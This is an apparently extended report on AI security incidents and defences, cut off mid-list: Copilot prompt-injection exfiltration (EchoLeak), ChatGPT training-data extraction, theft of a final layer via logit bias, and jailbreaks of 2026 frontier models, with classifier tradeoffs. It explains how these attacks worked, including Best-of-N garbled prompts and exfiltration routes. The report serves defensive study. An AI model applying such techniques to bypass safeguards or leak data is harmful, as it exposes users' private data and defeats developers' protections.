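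Blocking outbound links and images is one way to do this. If Copilot can't display an image from an unknown server, no wording in an email can make the browser request one. But the designer has to find every route by which data can leave. EchoLeak got past two rules of this kind, because one didn't cover a certain way of writing links and the other allowed requests to a service that would contact any server. Both gaps were ordinary software mistakes that Microsoft could patch and test as usual. An assistant that can use tools has more routes to block. It might write stolen data to a public code repository, or reveal one bit of information by whether it uses a tool that the attacker can observe.

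An organisation can also reduce what Copilot can read by labelling sensitive files and blocking Copilot from summarising them. Ravia wrote that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Labels could still have protected some files without stopping the attack on the rest.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot could not have combined an outsider's email with internal files, and EchoLeak would have failed. But the rule would also prevent Copilot from comparing a customer's email with the company's notes on that customer, which is the kind of task people want such an assistant for. Reddy and Gujral accept a similar limitation when they recommend keeping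 external messages apart from internal documents.

Another option is to require user confirmation. For example, Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft considers this very effective in some cases, though less convenient. It would not have helped with EchoLeak, because users don't expect to approve the loading of an image.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

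In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a more thorough attempt to build the missing boundary outside the model. The design uses two language models and an ordinary program, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted data but can't use any tools. The program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before every tool call.

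Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's message. The privileged model writes the plan before either model has read the message, so nothing in the message can add a step. If an attacker has altered the address, the quarantined model may well return the wrong one. But the program records that the address came from an untrusted source, and a policy can forbid sending the report there. This is fairly close to a parameterised query, where the plan acts as the command and the message can only supply a value.

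*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while performing about as well on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds CaMeL much more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with a modest loss of usefulness. It predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

A good score on AgentDojo is not enough reason to trust CaMeL, since Spotlighting had one too. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on the attack paper. The better reason for confidence in CaMeL is that its checks are in ordinary code, which applies the same rule however persuasive the text is.

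Even so, the protection depends on how well people write the policies. A policy that covers tools but not what the assistant displays would have missed EchoLeak, where the data left through an image. A malicious email could also still cause the quarantined model to produce a false summary. And some requests are hard to plan in advance. If a user says "do what my manager asks in this email", the correct actions depend on the email's contents.

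### Whether closing one route stopped the next

Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He wrote that the pattern appears wherever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Fixes to those other products had not protected Copilot, and a change on Microsoft's servers would not protect other companies' assistants.

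A vendor can look for variants of a flaw within a single product. Microsoft says it does this for every flaw outsiders report, which should help. Still, Aim found two services on the approved list that would pass data to an outside server. The first, in SharePoint, required the victim to accept an invitation, so the researchers kept looking until they found the one in Teams. Blocking only the Teams service would have left the slightly less convenient SharePoint attack in place.

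Copilot has had further leaks since EchoLeak. Microsoft's June 2026 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, describes CVE-2026-42824 in nearly the same words as EchoLeak, as a command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. Unlike EchoLeak, exploiting it requires some action by the user. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* concerns another leak from the same product. According to both advisories, Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem and customers don't need to do anything. The descriptions are too brief to establish whether either flaw involved prompt injection or an ordinary coding error, so customers can't tell whether the EchoLeak fix missed a closely related flaw.

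In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) began to filter prompt injections out of email in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The feature is on by default for customers with certain subscriptions, and it quarantines messages that it classifies as malicious with high confidence. This adds protection at the first step of the attack, more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. The filter should catch crude attacks, but an email like Aim's, which reads as a note to a colleague and never mentions AI, is much harder to detect.

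## Training data extracted from ChatGPT: blocking an exploit without removing its cause

EchoLeak exposed files that Copilot fetched while answering a question. A language model can also leak text from its own weights, because it can learn to reproduce some passages of its training data word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call retrieving the passages extraction. In 2023 a team extracted thousands of passages from ChatGPT, including people's contact details. OpenAI blocked the kind of request the team had used, but this did not remove any text from the model.

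### One word, repeated forever

Chatbot developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant, a step known as alignment. Alignment often includes teaching the model not to recite its training data, and at first this seemed to have worked on ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) had gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, continue random scraps of web text. Only 0.02 percent of its output belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with about 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format.

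The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then drifted into other text, which was often nonsense but sometimes came straight from its training data. "Company" produced training data over 164 times as often as "know", and words that the model splits into several tokens never worked. The researchers guessed that a long run of one token has a similar effect to the marker that separates documents during training, after which the model starts afresh.

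The team recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in query fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and a bitcoin address. The team also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9 percent of them. It estimated that a bigger budget could yield about a gigabyte of text, but the estimate assumes that ChatGPT behaves like GPT-Neo 6B, an open model the team had tested much more thoroughly.

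### How the team knew the text was memorised

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues needed another way to tell memorised text from plausible but invented text. They combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and indexed it for fast searching. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in this collection. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after the datasets, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that number to be safe.

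This method misses training data that is not in the collection. The researchers manually searched Google for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, whereas the automatic check had caught only 70.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) later raised a different problem with such measurements. A capable model can copy text already in its prompt, whether or not it saw that text in training, so researchers should run the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. This objection barely applies to the ChatGPT result, because the prompt there contained little besides one repeated word.

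### Patching the exploit

Nasr noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers recognised the output as training data on 31 July, sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Other people had found the same trick by early August but did not realise that the text was training data.

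The change visible to outsiders was a block on the request. When the news site 404 Media tried the attack for *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused. The site later reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT flagged such requests as breaches of OpenAI's rules.

The researchers had already explained in their blog post why a block of this kind would be incomplete. The request to repeat a word was an exploit. The underlying vulnerabilities were that ChatGPT had memorised much of its training data and that a user could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. They compared a filter on repeated words to a firewall that rejects any web request containing "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. The firewall stops one form of SQL injection, but the website behind it still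 builds its commands unsafely.

Nasr and colleagues also had direct evidence that alignment hides memorised text without removing it. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5 percent exactly, even though it had produced every passage before. The instruct model completed 75 percent. A standard memorisation test would therefore have made ChatGPT look safe before OpenAI blocked anything, and a good result afterwards would mean very little. The researchers recommend testing the base model as well as the finished product, which usually only the developer can do unless the weights are public.

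### Other ways to get the text out

New forms of the attack appeared within about two months. In January 2024, Dropbox security researchers Breitenbach and Wood reported variations that worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Bye Bye Bye*, 2024). OpenAI confirmed the findings and patched the vulnerabilities. A note in Dropbox's code repository describes the fix as more comprehensive prompt filtering, so OpenAI seems to have widened the block instead of changing what the model had stored. The peer-reviewed version of the original study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples.

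More recent work extracted training data without using repeated words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models. They gave each model a book's opening words, told it to continue with the exact original text, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many garbled versions of the instruction, with shuffled words and swapped characters, until the model complies with one. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly word-for-word stretches of the output. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

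| Model | Garbled instructions sent | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The table does not rank the models fairly, because each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model. The figures are also for an unusually well-memorised book. The team tried eleven books in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures may not apply to the products people use now.

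Disclosure had a limited effect. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025 and found on 9 December that their method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface by 29 November. Retiring a model completely fixes the problem for that model, but Ahmed and colleagues do not say whether their report influenced Anthropic's decision.

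Open-weight models are more vulnerable to extraction because users can run them without the developer's filters. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered entire books from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B after giving it only a short piece of the original text.

### Removing duplicates

Whether output filters deal adequately with memorised text depends on which policy the developer needs to satisfy. Ahmed and colleagues describe a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, which found that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. If that view prevails, even a perfect output filter would not solve the legal problem. For private data, a filter has to anticipate every way a user might ask for the data. Both problems are reasons to try to prevent memorisation.

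Repetition in the training data is one of the best-established causes of memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), in its summary of earlier research, reports that memorisation rises consistently with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data. Developers can therefore remove duplicates before training, which is a relatively modest step but does not fix a model that has already been trained.

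Removing duplicates from training data can have only a small benefit. Pythia is a family of open models trained in pairs, one on the original data and one on the same data with duplicates removed. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each model, counted the distinct memorised 50-token sequences, and estimated how many they would find if they kept generating text.

| Model | Sequences found | Estimated total |
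|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, duplicates removed | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Removing duplicates cut the estimated total by about 5 percent for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one. Both deduplicated models produced slightly more memorised sequences in the sample. The researchers blame the method for being too coarse. If it compares whole documents, for example, it can miss a paragraph that appears in thousands of different ones. They could not fully explain the higher rate of leakage. The result counts against this form of deduplication, but finer methods may work better.

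Developers also create repetition when they train on the same data several times. Nasr and colleagues found that more passes made more of the data extractable, and they suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way. Longer training lets developers use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, so a developer who cuts the number of passes may have to accept higher running costs or a weaker model.

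### Differential privacy and retraining

Differential privacy is a stricter approach, because it puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Suppose *M* is a training procedure that involves some randomness, and *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

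Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker studying the model learns very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formal guarantee is weak, although real attacks may learn much less than the limit allows.

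The usual way to achieve this is to cap each record's influence on every training step and then add random noise. This takes more computing time because the program has to measure each record's influence separately. It also makes the model less accurate, particularly on facts that appear only a few times, because the procedure cannot distinguish rare facts from private ones. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the chosen ε, the amount of data and the model itself.

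The guarantee also weakens when data is repeated. If someone's address appears in ten records, the factor that covers all ten is e^(10ε). With ε at 1, the limit rises from about 2.7 for one record to about 22,000 for ten. To protect the address, a developer has to remove the extra copies first or treat them all as one record, so differential privacy does not replace deduplication.

Both methods require a new training run if the model already exists, which can cost more than the developer is willing to pay, as with the GPT-3 bug that OpenAI left unfixed. Retraining alone also achieves little, because the same procedure on the same data will probably produce similar memorisation, and a larger model may memorise more. When Nasr and colleagues sampled two versions of Meta's LLaMA, the one with 65 billion parameters produced nearly five times as many different memorised sequences as the one with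 7 billion. Unlearning, a way of making a finished model forget chosen material, would avoid a full training run but has other problems.

### How an API gave away part of a model

Several of the same researchers later extracted some of the weights of two OpenAI models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered each model's final layer through OpenAI's API, the interface that other programs use to send requests. This time a change to the API dealt with most of the problem.

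The attack depends on the shape of the final layer. Before it chooses a token, a language model summarises the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer is a table of weights, *W*, which turns those *h* numbers into *l* scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

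As a result, the scores contain much less variety than their number suggests. If *h* were 2, every list of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and anyone who had seen two different outputs could produce all the others by combining them. In general, suppose an attacker sends *n* prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side in a table *Q*. Then

*Q* = *W* × *H*

where *H* contains the *n* hidden states. The rank of a table is the number of its columns that cannot be made by combining the others. The rank of *Q* can't be greater than *h*, however many prompts the attacker sends, and with enough varied prompts it will almost always equal *h*. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until new outputs stop adding anything new, and the rank at that point is the size of the hidden state.

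Computers round numbers, so the extra columns never match perfectly. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits *Q* into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. On Pythia 1.4B, the strengths fell sharply after the 2,047th pattern, one short of the model's true hidden size of 2,048.

The same calculation also recovers every weight in the final layer, *W*, but mixed together by an unknown square table *G*. Singular value decomposition writes *Q* as *U* × Σ × *V*ᵀ, where *U* × Σ equals *W* × *G*. The attacker cannot work out the exact original weights from outputs alone, because different sets of weights can give identical outputs.

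No commercial API that the team knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Log-probabilities are the scores after all of them have been shifted by the same amount so that the probabilities add up to one. The API's logit bias setting let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised four tokens by a large, known amount so that they joined the most likely token in the top five. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the shift, so after removing the known boost, the researchers had the original scores of the four tokens relative to that of the most likely token. They could then repeat this with the next four tokens until they had covered the vocabulary.

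OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that the team had found the correct hidden sizes.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

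The estimates are for layers that Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract, to protect the weights. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen final layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, where the calculations are no longer linear. The attack still mattered because it was the first precise theft of weights from a commercial language model.

### Closing the leak without changing the weights

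The team sent notices in December 2023 to every service it knew to be vulnerable, and to some that were not. According to the researchers' blog post about the attack, Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, and neither had to retrain a model.

This made the attack more expensive, but not impossible. Even without log-probabilities, an attacker can raise one token's bias little by little until the model picks that token, which reveals how far it was behind the model's top choice. Carlini and colleagues calculated that having both logit bias and log-probabilities made the attack about ten times cheaper. A company could block all the published versions by removing logit bias, and Anthropic, which had never offered it, was not vulnerable. But developers also use logit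 bias for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model to certain words. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still stop the attack.

The change does not affect copies of a layer made before March 2024, which stay accurate for as long as OpenAI uses the same weights. The researchers also warned that other settings, such as the one that controls randomness, might leak scores too.

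Even so, OpenAI could do far more about the final-layer leak than about memorised text. The layer leaked because the API let users combine two optional features, and most customers could do without the combination. A tester can check that it is blocked by sending a request that uses both features. Memorised passages leak through the model's ordinary written answers, which OpenAI cannot block because they are what customers pay for. It can only try to recognise the bad answers, or the requests that lead to them, one kind at a time.

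## Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: safeguards, retesting and withdrawal

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Developers usually respond by learning to recognise and block the bad requests or answers, as OpenAI did with the repeated-word attack. But in June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, although British government testers had got past its safeguards in every round of testing.

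### Who told whom about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, which were meant to prevent the public from using the most dangerous of those abilities.

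Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure would require. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

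The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm and did not include details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

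Amazon's role is well established, but much of the rest is in dispute. Anthropic confirmed Amazon's role in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and CNN had identified Amazon through its own reporting, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic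 to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The 90-minute deadline may have come at the end of those talks, but the talks are hard to reconcile with the claim that the demand came without warning.

Financial Express also cites a *Politico* report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy's warning may have been a response to that request. The newspaper also cites a *Semafor* report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company, and it is unclear what evidence the officials had.

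The main dispute is over how serious the jailbreak was. The government said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic said the model had only identified some simple vulnerabilities, and later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. To support its view, Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

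Anthropic's tests are decent evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything unusually dangerous, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained from a harder target. Anthropic also had a stake in the results, because it strongly wanted to put its models back on sale.

### What changed before access returned

Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

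The main technical change was a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for prohibited requests and answers. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier is a form of alleviation, since Anthropic doesn't describe any change to Fable 5 itself.

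Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from the tests. Another part of the department had restricted the models because the old safeguards failed.

The restored access was also conditional. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

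A 99 percent block rate falls short of a fix because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may draw attention to the account. The filter therefore depends on other measures that make retrying difficult.

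### How the classifiers work

A developer can use separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. The input classifier can block a request before it reaches the model. The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it, and can cut it off partway if a harmless-looking request has produced something prohibited.

Running a careful check on every message would be slow and expensive, so developers often work in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the following sequence:

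1. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. Most conversations don't, and need no further check.
2. A slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, reads the flagged conversations and decides whether the response falls into a prohibited category.
3. If it does, the system blocks the response.

GPT-5.6 Sol has an additional classifier that monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. If these resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. On examples chosen to be difficult, the whole system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases.

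These layers contribute more to preventing misuse than the model's own training does. In OpenAI's tests without them, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that when the layers are in place, the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

Developers also have to choose which requests their safeguards block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then reaches material that Anthropic would not have minded releasing. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than before, and argues that Amazon's technique never got beyond it. Anthropic can therefore accept that someone bypassed its safeguards and still deny that anything harmful got out.

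Anthropic's published research gives a better idea of what classifiers can do. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content the model may and may not produce. They had a language model write many examples of each kind, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation. It judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and runs a light check on all traffic to select the exchanges that need a heavier one.

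| | *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks, compared with 86% without the classifiers | No attack in over 1,700 hours of testing got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions |
| Refusals on real traffic | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of traffic |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more to run the model | One-fortieth of the cost of the team's basic single-stage version |

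The table can't show exactly how much the newer system improved, because the attack results come from different tests and the two cost figures have different baselines. Both papers also cover a fairly narrow range of prohibited content, mostly about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter, because a defender and an attacker looking for a flaw in the same program may send identical requests.

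### What a stricter filter costs

Even small refusal rates like these affect many requests at a large service. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful ones, or 950. The table shows the effect on harmless requests at three false-refusal rates. The first two rates match the refusal figures above, assuming every refusal was a mistake, and the third is a hypothetical rate for a stricter filter.

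| False-refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked each day | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 53 |
| 0.38% | 380,000 | 400 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,053 |

Even with the most accurate of these filters, about 98 percent of blocked requests would be harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. That percentage would be roughly the same if the filter caught every harmful request. A developer therefore can't treat a blocked request as proof of bad intent.

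A user's chance of getting a false refusal rises with the number of requests they make. A programmer whose coding assistant sends 200 requests in a day would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false refusal at the 0.05 percent rate. The chance would be 53 percent at 0.38 percent and 87 percent at 1 percent. These figures assume that false refusals are spread evenly, but they probably fall mostly on people such as security engineers, whose ordinary work looks like an attack.

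Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 makes each mistake less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. OpenAI similarly lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The extra refusals are a form of regression, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

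### Retraining a classifier on a reported attack

A classifier is much smaller than the model it protects, so a developer can retrain it quickly. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak and asked how well a developer could block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The method works roughly as follows:

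1. The developer receives a working jailbreak and confirms that it works.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, for example by changing the wording or the prohibited subject.
3. The developer retrains the input classifier to block the variants.
4. The developer tests the new classifier on variants left out of the training, and on harmless requests, to see whether it now refuses too much.
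5. The new classifier replaces the old one on the developer's servers, and customers have nothing to install.

After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15. This difference matters because attackers can choose attacks unlike the ones a developer has seen. The results also depended on the quality and number of the variants.

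This partly contradicts Lohn and Hoffman's claim that machine-learning flaws are harder to patch. Retraining a classifier is far cheaper than retraining the model behind it, and the new classifier reaches every user of a hosted model at once, whereas Apache's fix took longer to reach some of Red Hat's customers. The claim is stronger if a patch has to remove the cause, since the model behind the classifier can still do everything it could before.

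### GPT-5.6 Sol and the jailbreaks that kept coming back

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and, at the government's request, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal arrangement. The White House approved a wider release on 8 July, and the public got access the next day. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process.

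The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had attacked the safeguards in several rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI tried again. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often needed only hours to create the jailbreaks, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

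OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. AISI retested improved versions of the safeguards and broke them each time. OpenAI does not report a round in which AISI tested the final version and could not break it.

AISI could read the exact policy and the safety model's reasoning, and it saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. An ordinary attacker would not have this information and would probably take longer to find the same jailbreaks, though nobody has published how much longer. Four private testing organisations also received unusually detailed access, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

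OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI tested the best attack on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the early safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent, and after further changes it solved none. This retest is useful because it checks a complete attack on realistic tasks, but the zero applies to only one attack.

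OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It argued that severe harm requires a long chain of successful steps, with barriers along the way, and that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It also thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so releasing it widely would help defenders more than attackers.

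AISI's jailbreaks worked across long tasks, which is what OpenAI most wanted to prevent. OpenAI says it worries less about jailbreaks for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and an attacker would need a new jailbreak for each. AISI's jailbreaks weaken that argument, so OpenAI's case depends more on the limits of the model's abilities and on catching attackers after a jailbreak succeeds.

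### Bans and restricted access

A developer has to track an account's activity over time to catch attackers, because a single request to analyse a program may be innocent, while fifty attempts to combine exploits probably aren't. OpenAI may run an automated review, and sometimes a human one, on an account that reaches a risk threshold. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. Businesses that serve many people through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

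Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this requirement has reduced customers' goodwill. Neither company's measures remove the vulnerability. Bans make it harder for an attacker to keep trying jailbreaks until one works, though a banned attacker may be able to open another account.

Under restricted access, a developer blocks the riskiest abilities for the public and offers them to people whose identity and work it has checked. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted security professionals. It completed 95 percent of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test, compared with 1.5 percent for the standard guarded GPT-5.6, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The gap gives some idea of how much legitimate work the public filter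 blocks. Vetting adds risks, since someone could steal a trusted account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security to use its most capable cyber models.

### What counts as a jailbreak, and when it is closed

A company that pays for reports of jailbreaks has to define the term carefully, because almost any model will occasionally produce output it shouldn't. Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions given to participants. Nobody managed this in an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts.

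That prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic put a more practical version online in February 2025 as a challenge with eight levels. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Such results depend heavily on how strict the filter is and how many people attack it.

OpenAI's testers used a similar standard for GPT-5.6. An attack had to produce prohibited answers to several examples, judged against written criteria, and OpenAI then tried it on longer hacking tasks to decide how urgent it was. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

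- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
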